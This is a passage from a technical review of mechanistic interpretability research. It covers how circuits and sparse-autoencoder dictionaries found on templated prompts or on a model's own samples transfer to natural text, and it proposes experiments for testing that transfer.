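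The slope can vary a lot between the two prompts, so newer methods move the input from corrupted to clean in small steps. EAP-IG, which Wu and colleagues call the current state of the art, multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step. Suppose an edge's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, and the slope is 0.2 in the first step and 0.8 in the second. EAP-IG scores the edge 0.5 and CEAP scores it 0.2. CEAP's score is closer to what the edge contributed, because the activation had stopped changing by the time the slope was steep.

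Finally, the researcher averages the scores over many prompt pairs, keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages, and removes any that no longer connect to anything. To check the circuit, they run the clean prompt with every edge outside it held at its corrupted value. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of $B$ that remains, ideally 1. If $B$ is 1.1 for the full model and 0.99 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.9.

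### How the prompts shape the circuit

The averaging step works much like the average loss of a dictionary. If a share $p_k$ of the prompts comes from template $k$, and edge $e$ has an average score of $s_{e,k}$ on that template, then its overall score is

$$\bar{s}_e = \sum_k p_k\, s_{e,k}.$$

An edge that scores 0.4 on 5% of the prompts and zero on the rest averages 0.02, so the method selects an edge that scores 0.03 on every prompt ahead of it. The method also takes absolute values only after averaging, so an edge that scores +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half averages zero and is dropped.

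The corrupted prompt matters as much as the clean one, since an edge gets a nonzero score only if its activation differs between them. If the two prompts are "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", both need a verb next, so an edge that only detects that a verb is due should score about zero. If the corrupted prompt were a random sentence from the web, that edge could enter the circuit.

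Templates suit this method well because every prompt has the same structure and the researcher can produce the corrupted version by changing a single word. With text sampled from the model, a researcher would have to search for places where the behaviour occurs and write a corrupted version of each one. The samples would be more varied, though, since they would contain the task in whatever wordings the model tends to use.

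### Swapping the contrast text

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, measured how much the contrast text matters. They wanted to steer models, meaning to change their behaviour by adding vectors to their activations. To find the vectors, they ran Gemma 2 2B with public SAEs at four layers and linked two latents in successive SAE layers whenever both were active on a prompt and their directions were at least slightly similar. They scored each link by how often it appeared on target prompts, such as toxic web text, minus how often it appeared on contrast prompts. They kept the top 30 links and, at each layer, used the average direction of the linked latents as the steering vector. They call these graphs circuits, but the links show only that latents occur together, because they did not patch the latents to test whether one causes the other.

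They then kept the target prompts and changed the contrast prompts. The table gives the edge overlap with the original circuit (links in both circuits divided by links in either) and the cosine similarity between the steering vectors. For the re-split row, they randomly divided the target and contrast prompts again, so both sets changed.

| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: vector similarity | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: vector similarity |
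|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Random re-split of the original data | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| OpenWebText | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

With 30 links in each circuit, an overlap of 0.07 means the two circuits share 4 links. Part of the drop is ordinary instability, since the random re-split alone lowered the overlap to 0.43. The vectors changed less than the links because each is an average over many latents. Steering with the OpenWebText version still reduced the toxicity score by 0.118, compared with 0.167 for the original. A similarity of 0.60 is still modest, since only 36% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

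For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed), the circuits found with the two general corpora as contrast text shared no links with the original circuit, and steering had no effect. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the sycophancy prompts being multiple-choice questions when the contrast text was not. A link tied to the layout of answer options might appear on every target prompt and never in web text, for a score of 1. A link tied to agreeing with the user might appear on 60% of target prompts and 20% of web text, for a score of 0.4. Layout links could then fill all 30 places in the circuit. When the contrast prompts are also multiple-choice questions, the layout link scores zero.

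Comparing real prompts with a model's samples could cause the same problem. Generated text has its own formatting patterns, and any formatting difference between the two sets would look like part of the task.

### Different templates for one task

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts written from several templates and traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. They chose a circuit size at which the average deviation from perfect faithfulness was below 0.2, then measured the edge overlap between every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none between groups, although every prompt tested the same rule of grammar. They found the same dependence on templates in Pythia-160M, and in both models on two other tasks, indirect-object identification (choosing the right name to end a sentence) and "greater-than"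 (completing a range of years with a later year).

Noise can't explain this result, because the method repeatedly found similar edges within each group. Circuits also vary with the sample of prompts. When the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from one pool of about 10,000 and traced a circuit on each, the four circuits differed, though CEAP's agreed with each other at least as well as EAP-IG's did. A better scoring method reduces this variation, whereas the template effect seems to come from the model.

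They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in endless ways. In one case, they used the circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model came to favour singular verbs instead. This is a warning for anyone who wants to control a model through its circuits, but their conclusion about complete circuits goes further than the data. The agreement templates gave two groups of circuits, far fewer than one per template. If most wordings fall into a handful of groups, tracing a circuit for each group would be feasible, and a varied corpus might be a good way to find the groups.

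Edge overlap also does not show whether a circuit found on one group of prompts would work on the other. If the model has redundant routes, two circuits could share few edges and still both carry the signal. Testing this would require running each circuit on the other group's prompts.

One possible remedy is to train models with very few nonzero weights, which makes their circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues tested such models on two coding tasks, including closing a string with the matching quotation mark. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may have reused a few parts for everything instead of using a single method for each task.

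### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers who found it in 2023 described a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues added one or two short sentences about Mary to the prompts, so that her name also appeared two or three times and the algorithm should fail.

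The table compares the full model with the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. Each score is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong name.

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original prompts) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. On the last kind of prompt, the scores correspond to choosing the right name over the wrong one about 77% of the time for the model and 96% for the circuit. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can become extreme when the model's score is small, but the difference between the circuit's score and the model's also grew, from 0.37 to 1.95.

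Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the test procedure. When researchers test this circuit, they replace the activations on every path outside it with averages. On the original prompts, only the second mention of John mattered to the heads that detect repeated names, so the circuit includes only that path. On the altered prompts, the full model's heads also respond to the second mention of Mary, which interferes with suppressing John. The averaging removes that input from the circuit, so its heads always suppress John, which is always the wrong answer.

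When the researchers traced new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same heads, plus additional edges from the extra words. Edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% when the right name appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. This is the best case for reuse across prompts, yet the original circuit, used unchanged, predicted the model's behaviour badly. Comparing only the lists of components would not have revealed this. All the prompts came from templates, so the experiment doesn't show how well the circuit works on natural sentences.

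### Circuits checked on natural text

Two studies from 2026 took a circuit found on artificial prompts and tested it on text written by people. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then when A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Xu searched for these heads with 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a pair of random tokens and ending with the first token of that pair. In OLMoE, an open model with about 1 billion parameters active at a time, four heads gave the right position at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly.

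Removing those four heads lowered the model's accuracy on the artificial sequences from 4.8% to zero, while removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.3%. Xu then removed the heads while running the model on OpenWebText, and measured the effect only where the correct next token had appeared earlier in the text. Accuracy fell 7.5 times as much as it did when random heads were removed, and the model's score for the correct token fell 13.5 times as much. In Pythia 410M, the induction heads found on the artificial sequences therefore also contributed to predictions on natural text.

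Xu concludes that the circuit found on the artificial sequences is the one that does induction on real text. The result more clearly supports the weaker claim that these heads help the model predict repeated tokens there. The condition on the next token is loose, because a word like "the" meets it in almost any paragraph, whether or not a phrase is repeated. The test also does not rule out other heads that do induction on natural text but not on random tokens. The ratios also depend on which random heads are used for comparison, and Xu mostly used a single draw. On the artificial sequences, eight other draws with a larger set of heads left OLMoE's accuracy between 3.9% and 15.6%.

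In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) reduced Pythia 1B's circuit for subject-verb agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. They used prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", with singular or plural subjects. Ten of the neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject position. The head carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the probability of each verb form.

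They measured the circuit in two ways. Let $G$ be the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, and let $G_{\text{twin}}$ be the same difference, for the same two verbs, on the version of the sentence whose subject has the other number. Then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{removed}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{twin}}},$$

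where $G_{\text{removed}}$ is the value when averages replace the circuit's activations, and $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is the value when activations from the twin sentence replace them. Sufficiency is 100% if swapping the circuit's activations has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

| Sentences | Number of pairs | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template used to find the circuit | 192 | 78% | 83% |
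| Subject relative clause ("The guard that liked the doctor") | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause ("The guard that the doctor liked") | 192 | 76% | 80% |
| Subject directly before the verb | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from WikiText | 80 | 73% | 82% |

The circuit did almost as well on the WikiText sentences as on its own template, which is the clearest evidence here that a circuit can carry over from artificial prompts to natural ones. But the sentences were a favourable sample, because Yao and colleagues picked them by hand, wrote the twin sentences themselves and changed past-tense verbs to the present. All 80 begin with "The" and a noun, and most continue with a prepositional phrase, like the template, so they test new vocabulary and longer phrases more than new grammar.

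The circuit also worked under most deliberate changes to the template. Extra adjectives, an opening phrase, new subjects and new verbs all left sufficiency between 81% and 88%. But adding one adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut it to 42%. Without the adverb, swapping the circuit's activations moved the average $G$ from 3.48 to −2.30, so the model switched to the other verb form. With the adverb, the swap only lowered the average $G$ from 3.70 to 0.56, and the model still preferred the original form. The full model handled the sentences with the adverb well, so it must have used something outside the circuit.

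Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun phrase. None of the 80 WikiText openings ends in an adverb like "often", but such openings are common in ordinary writing, so a random sample would probably have given a lower score.

The two agreement results can both be right, because a route can keep most of its effect while the edges around it change. Wu and colleagues compared which edges mattered in GPT-2 small, while Yao and colleagues tested whether one fixed route through a larger model still had an effect. Yao and colleagues also say their circuit is incomplete, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal. The adverb result suggests one way a model could end up with separate groups of circuits for different templates.

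None of the five studies traced a circuit on text that the model had sampled freely. Xu's random sequences are the furthest from natural text, yet the heads found with them still mattered on web pages, which gives some reason to expect that circuits found on samples would hold too. The failures in the agreement and indirect-object studies are a reason for caution, because they came from ordinary changes of wording. A model's samples would contain many of those changes, so a circuit averaged over samples could well be broader than one from a single template. It would still not cover wording that the model seldom writes.

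### Whether simple, frequent mechanisms transfer better

The mechanisms that transferred successfully, copying and agreement, are ones a model needs on almost every page. The indirect-object circuit and the sycophancy graph, which concern more specialised behaviour, did worse. A plausible reason is that a mechanism with more steps has more places where a change of wording can matter. If each step carried over to a new kind of text with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a two-step mechanism would carry over intact 81% of the time and a five-step one 59%. Induction has roughly two steps. In Xu's models, heads that attend to the previous token prepare the information that induction heads use, and removing eight of them from OLMoE cut accuracy on the artificial sequences from 4.8% to 0.3%. Nainani and colleagues list five types of head in the indirect-object circuit.

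However, the evidence for the pattern is weak. In GPT-2 small, the near-zero overlap between templates was found on agreement, even though agreement is about as simple and frequent as a grammatical task can be. The tests also differed in difficulty, since the altered indirect-object prompts were designed to break the circuit and the WikiText sentences were chosen because they fit it. A fair comparison would apply the same wording changes to a simple task and a composed one in the same model.

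Xu also reports, from a companion paper, that different model families rely on different attention patterns for composed tasks such as indirect-object identification. This finding is about transfer between models and doesn't show that one model changes its method from one text to another.

When the prompts are sampled from the model, common tasks are also easier to study. A large corpus of the model's text contains thousands of sentences with a subject and a verb, so a researcher could find plenty of clean prompts for subject-verb agreement. For a task that the model rarely does unprompted, the samples might contain too few examples to trace any circuit.

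### Circuits traced through transcoders

A circuit traced through transcoders depends on both the text used to fit the transcoders and the prompts used for tracing, and either alone can make it fail on natural text.

To see the effect of the corpus, write the output of an MLP as the transcoder's output plus an error, $\text{MLP}(x) = \text{TC}(x) + \varepsilon(x)$. Leaving out a constant, what this MLP adds to the input of a later latent $j$ with encoder direction $e_j$ is

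$$\sum_i f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j) \;+\; \varepsilon(x) \cdot e_j .$$

The circuit describes only the sum over latents. Suppose the sum adds 1.9 and the error adds 0.1 on text like the fitting corpus, so the circuit accounts for 95% of the total. If the sum adds 0.8 and the error adds 1.2 on another kind of text, the circuit accounts for 40%, and the rest comes from computation that the transcoder has no latents for. The weights $d_i \cdot e_j$ are the same in both cases, so inspecting them doesn't reveal the difference.

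A transcoder can also fail in a worse way, by identifying the wrong cause. Suppose that $a$ is 1 when a text contains a list, $b$ is 1 when a sentence introduces the list, and each is otherwise 0. An MLP computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only if both are present. If every list in the fitting text has an introduction, a latent that reads $a$ alone reproduces the MLP perfectly, and so does one that reads $b$ alone. The loss can't distinguish either from the correct latent. On a real document with a list but no introduction, the MLP outputs 0 and the first of these latents outputs 1. A researcher who used that latent to trace the circuit on the model's own replies would conclude that the list alone drives the later computation, and no test on similar replies would reveal the mistake.

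Samples repeat the same combinations of features, which makes this kind of mistake more likely. Chris Olah's point about transcoders and mechanisms applies here, but the fitting text also determines which false mechanisms can pass as real.

Transcoders could lose accuracy on unfamiliar text, as the general SAE in the boosting experiments did on chemistry and Russian, and there is reason to expect them to be more fragile than SAEs. An SAE's input is the vector it has to reproduce, so it can approximate an unfamiliar vector with its nearest latents. A transcoder has to predict the result of a nonlinear computation, so it can go wrong even when every feature in the text is familiar and only the combination is new, as with the list that has no introduction.

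The choice of prompts also limits the circuit, because a latent that is inactive on all of them cannot appear in it. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this limit by reading connections from the weights alone, but this does not remove errors from the text the dictionary was fitted on.

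## How to test whether a dictionary or circuit transfers

The two missing experiments are matching latents fitted on the model's samples with latents fitted on real text, and tracing a circuit on freely generated text. Both need fairly little compute. Cho and colleagues trained all their SAEs on one consumer graphics card. The best model for a first attempt is one with a public pretraining corpus, such as Pythia.

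### Fitting the dictionaries

The test uses two corpora with the same number of tokens, one of real text and one that the model generates from the start token at temperature 1 without truncation. Part of each corpus is held back for evaluation. At least three dictionaries are then fitted on the rest of each corpus, with different random seeds but the same layer, design, size, sparsity and number of training tokens. Three dictionaries per corpus give three pairs within the real text, three within the samples and nine across the two.

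For this test, real-text dictionaries trained with different seeds should differ in their training documents as well as their starting weights. The samples and the real text necessarily consist of different documents, so if the real-text dictionaries all saw the same documents, the ordinary effect of changing documents would be mistaken for a failure of the samples. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed determined both an SAE's starting weights and which texts it saw. Gerasimov and colleagues fed every SAE the same activations in the same order, so their dictionaries differed only in initialisation.

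Fitting a dictionary on a second web corpus is also useful, because the model's samples could match the pretraining corpus poorly but no worse than ordinary web text does.

### Scoring each dictionary on both texts

Measure explained variance and the rise in cross-entropy loss for every dictionary on both held-out texts. The comparison that matters is between dictionaries on the same real text:

$$\Delta = \text{EV}_{\text{real-fitted}}(\text{real text}) - \text{EV}_{\text{sample-fitted}}(\text{real text}).$$

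Comparing one dictionary's scores on samples and on real text is less informative, because some text is easier to reconstruct whatever the dictionary.

The test should also score each subject or source separately. If a sample-fitted dictionary loses 20 points of explained variance on legal text, and legal text makes up 0.5% of tokens, the overall average falls by only about 0.1 points. A large gap on real text shows that the dictionary does not transfer, but a small gap does not establish that it has the right latents.

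### Matching latents against the seed ceiling

You can match the latents of each pair of dictionaries one-to-one by decoder direction and compute the shared feature ratio at a threshold of 0.7. The ratio between two real-text dictionaries is the seed ceiling, because a sample-fitted dictionary can't be expected to match a real-text dictionary better than a second real-text dictionary does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dictionary has 16,384 latents and that the match between the corpora is 0.40, or about 6,550 latents.

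- If the seed ceiling is 0.45, two real-text dictionaries share about 7,370 latents. Using samples costs only about 820 more matches than changing the seed and documents does, and the match reaches 89% of the ceiling.
- If the seed ceiling is 0.80, two real-text dictionaries share about 13,110 latents. Using samples costs about 6,550 more matches, and the match reaches only half of the ceiling.

In the first case, the samples did nearly as well as fresh real text would have. In the second, the choice of text changed the dictionary a great deal, although the match between the corpora is the same in both cases.

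A low ceiling also makes the test weak. With a ceiling of 0.45, more than half of the latents have no match even in another real-text dictionary, so a poor match for those latents is no evidence against the samples. FaithfulSAE's dictionaries for LLaMA 3.1 8B had ceilings of about 0.1, which would make the comparison almost useless. A smaller dictionary or an L1 design may be better for this test, even if it reconstructs somewhat less accurately, because both tend to agree better across seeds.

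Gerasimov and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching gave nearly identical sets of matched latents between two seeds, with an overlap of 0.978. The two rules could disagree more between dictionaries fitted on different corpora. If a latent has a close neighbour in the other dictionary but no one-to-one partner, feature splitting is a likely cause. The matching threshold is arbitrary, so it's best to report the match and the ceiling at several thresholds.

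### Finding which latents were lost

Next, list the real-text latents that have no partner in the sample-fitted dictionary, and sort them by how often they are active on real text. Latents that differ between seeds also tend to be rarer, so the list needs the same comparison with a second real-text dictionary. This invented table continues the example with a ceiling of 0.80:

| Activity on real text | Real-text latents | Partner in another real-text dictionary | Partner in a sample-fitted dictionary |
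|---|---|---|---|
| More than once per 1,000 tokens | 6,000 | 5,400 (90%) | 4,200 (70%) |
| Once per 1,000 to once per 10,000 | 6,384 | 5,107 (80%) | 1,954 (31%) |
| Less than once per 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,600 (65%) | 400 (10%) |

The samples did worst on rare latents, as expected if they leave out rare subjects. But they also lost 1,200 of the most active latents, which missing subjects probably don't explain. The researcher should check whether these latents have close neighbours and whether they respond to formatting that differs between the corpora.

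Using several seeds makes it possible to judge individual latents. If a latent from one real-text dictionary has a partner in both other real-text dictionaries but in none of the three sample-fitted ones, it was probably lost because of the samples. If it has no partner in any of the five, the seed is the more likely cause.

Measuring rare latents takes a lot of text, since a latent active once per million tokens will be active only about 30 times in 30 million tokens. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares latents in different layers of Gemma 2 2B and, to avoid dead latents, keeps only those active at least 30 times in 1.28 million tokens. This removes any latent active less than about once per 43,000 tokens. In a transfer test, that filter would discard many of the latents most at risk of not transferring, though it may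 be fine for comparing layers.

### Comparing matched latents on both texts

Two latents can have the same decoder direction but be active on different tokens, because the encoder determines when a latent is active. The check is to run both dictionaries over the same real text and compare the two latents' firing rates and token-by-token activations, then repeat the comparison on the model's generated text.

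The most worrying pairs of latents agree on samples but disagree on real text. Suppose two matched latents for legal citations are both active on 0.02% of sample tokens, but on real text the real-fitted one is active on 0.05% of tokens and the sample-fitted one on 0.4%. The sample-fitted latent may respond to any number in brackets. It would still look like a citation latent on the samples if they rarely contained bracketed numbers outside citations.

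The researcher should also compare the real passages that activate each latent most. One way is to mix each latent's top 20 passages together and ask a person or a language model to sort them into two groups. If the judge does no better than chance, the latents probably respond to much the same thing, at least when most active. This avoids written descriptions, which can be vague enough to fit both latents. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes the related point that scoring a latent through a written explanation mixes up the quality of the explanation with how interpretable the latent is.

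### Probing with one latent and with all of them

One test is to train classifiers on labelled real text, once with the best single latent and once with all latents. If a sample-fitted dictionary does worse with one latent than a dictionary fitted on real text, but equally well with all of them, it has the same fault as the SAEs for the retrained Pythia models. The version relevant to a researcher without real text is to choose the single latent on labelled samples and then measure its accuracy on real text.

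Small differences in these scores may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The most reliable test was sae-probes, which uses 113 classification datasets. With one latent, the accuracy of two single runs had to differ by more than 0.004 to exceed the noise. SAEBench's original version of this test, which uses five datasets, needed a difference of 0.035.

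These thresholds account only for randomness in the evaluation. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On the original single-latent test, a different variant scored best with each seed. A difference between a sample-fitted and a real-text dictionary therefore needs to hold across seeds.

Chanin advises against two other SAEBench tests, SCR and TPP, because at some settings their scores got worse as an SAE trained for longer. Gupte and colleagues got mixed results from these removal tests, and those results now look like weak evidence in either direction.

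### Intervening on matched latents

A researcher who edits a model through a latent needs to know whether the matched latent has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with SAEs that differed only in their seed. The test removes a latent's contribution from the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the output, $\delta$. It then does the same with the matched latent from the other SAE to get $\delta'$. The error is

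$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over held-out images. Li counts a pair as passing if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first.

Of 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among the same latents. In these settings, no pair passed unless the similarities of its encoder directions and its decoder directions both exceeded 0.7. Similar directions were not sufficient, since 208 of the 512 pairs above both thresholds still failed in the setting with the lowest pass rate.

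A formula for the same error at the edited layer explains why 0.7 is too lax for this purpose. With directions of length 1, the error there is

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations over all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation sizes. The best possible value of $r$ is $c\rho$, which leaves an error of $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair with $c = 0.7$ therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens. To get below 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87.

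The layer error takes much less compute because it does not require running the later layers. It gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. However, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on new images, so the layer error can't fully replace the output error. The researcher could screen all matched pairs with the layer error and run the full intervention on a random subset.

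In a language model, the output could be the next-token scores on held-out real text. The pass rate between sample-fitted and real-text dictionaries again needs a ceiling for comparison, the pass rate between two real-text dictionaries. Li's percentages can't serve as that ceiling because they come from vision models.

### Testing a circuit on natural text

You can test a circuit by finding it on prompts taken from the model's samples, then measuring how much of the behaviour it preserves on sentences people wrote. Those sentences should be chosen at random from the ones where the behaviour occurs, because hand-picked sentences, like the 80 from WikiText in the agreement study, may resemble the original prompts too closely. A second circuit of the same size, found on real text, gives a ceiling here too.

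The circuit should also do better than chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a circuit with random circuits, which can be the same size, and requires it to be more faithful than a chosen fraction of them. A second test checks whether removing the circuit from the model does more damage than removing a random one. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied the first test with ten random circuits and required the circuit to beat 80% of them. Its indirect-object circuit, with 0.4% of the model's nodes, passed even against random circuits with up to about 60% of the nodes.

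Ten random circuits are too few for a strong claim, because another random circuit would beat all ten about one time in eleven. With 99 random circuits, the chance falls to one in a hundred. Even then the test is easy to pass, because a small random selection of parts will often have no complete path from the input to the output. A circuit that preserves 30% of the behaviour on real text could beat every random circuit and still leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

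Reporting the circuit's and the model's raw scores also helps, because faithfulness can be far above 1, as it was on the altered indirect-object prompts. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits with faithfulness of 0.20 and 3.48 in the same model, for two types of sentences that mislead the reader about their structure.

A low score on natural text shows a failure to transfer only if the circuit did well on the prompts used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2's indirect-object task. A circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 0.29 on prompts written as letters, but its main problem was that it barely worked on the two-person prompts, where it scored 0.07. The circuit found on letters scored 0.40 on letters and 0.42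 on the two-person prompts.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) gives one encouraging example with natural questions. It extracted circuits for answering questions from a given passage, then removed them from the models and measured accuracy on three public datasets, including Natural Questions and HotPotQA. Removing these circuits lowered accuracy more than removing a random circuit did. This shows that the circuits matter on those questions, but not whether they are enough on their own to produce the answers.

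### Traps in the comparison

A dictionary fitted on a model's samples can look better than it is if those samples contain memorised passages that also appear in the real test text. Removing test documents that share long runs of tokens with either fitting corpus reduces this risk. For questions about deployment, text written after the model's training data ends is safer still, because the model can't have memorised it.

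Generated and real sequences must also be the same length. Cho and colleagues kept the length constant across corpora for each model, using 128 tokens for GPT-2, 512 for the Pythia and LLaMA models and 1,024 for Gemma. Comparing 128-token samples with 1,024-token web pages would mix the effect of length with the effect of source. Starting points matter too, because a sample generated from the start token begins like a new document, while web text cut into equal pieces mostly starts mid-document. Taking each real sequence from the beginning of its document removes this difference.

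Activations on start tokens have extremely large norms, which can distort a dictionary's average error. The simplest solution is to put the start token in front of every sequence in both corpora, then exclude its activation from fitting and scoring. For a chat model, the tokens that mark speakers' turns should be kept, since many chat-specific latents are active on them, but their scores should be reported separately.

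### Planted features

Every test so far compares one imperfect dictionary with another. Researchers can also build *planted* features into artificial activations, so that the right answer is known. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some are arranged in trees, so that a narrower feature can be active only if a broader one is, and some tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents and takes 15 to 20 minutes to fit on a single high-end GPU.

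The benchmark scores a dictionary by pairing each latent with a planted feature and averaging the similarities:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $w_j$ is a latent's direction, $d_i$ the paired feature's direction, $L$ the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. It also measures whether each latent is active when its feature is. These scores can disagree with reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, matched the planted features best and reconstructed poorly. A design called Matching Pursuit improved its reconstruction without learning the features.

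To imitate fitting on generated text, a researcher could make 500 of the more common features ten times rarer, fit dictionaries on both the original and the altered activations, and score them all on the original ones. This would measure how much the lower frequency harms a dictionary. It would also test the matching procedure, because the list of latents in the original dictionaries with no match in the altered ones should include most of the features that the altered dictionaries failed to learn.

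The artificial data limits this test. Every planted feature is a direction by construction, which may not be true of a language model's features, and the researcher has to decide which features the "samples" lack. The rarest feature fires with probability 0.0005, or about once per 2,000 activations, so the standard version doesn't include features as rare as a concept that occurs once in a million tokens. An SAE design that fails this test will probably fail on a real model, but passing doesn't show that it will work on one.

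### Reading a latent from the weights

One can also describe a latent without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare a latent's encoder direction with each input token's vector to find the tokens that should activate the latent. They then compare its decoder direction with the weights that turn the model's final activation into next-token scores, to find the tokens the latent should make more likely. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B raises the scores of "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

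To test transfer, the researcher can compare these lists for matched latents and use them to guess what the unmatched latents do. The lists are made without any evaluation text, so the text can't cause differences between them.

But most latents don't have a clear list. Liu and Deng called a latent semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. Averaged across layers, about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met this definition, though the exact share depends on cutoffs they set by inspecting layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers had a coherent list of output tokens, compared with over half at the last layer. The lists of input tokens worked best in the early layers. Gemma uses the same matrix for reading and predicting tokens, so its input and output lists are more alike and a second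 list adds less information.

Liu and Deng checked the lists by removing latents and measuring how much the score of each latent's top token changed. Removing a semantic latent had a larger effect than removing a comparable non-semantic one in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test. They ran these checks on the text that activated each latent most, so checking a description requires a corpus even though producing it doesn't.

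The descriptions also cover tokens and give little information about context. A latent for harmful requests, or one that is active only when a list follows an introduction, may have no list of tokens that identifies it. Reading the weights can't reveal latents that the dictionary never learned. If the samples left out a subject, the gap will show up only in a comparison with a dictionary fitted on text that includes that subject.
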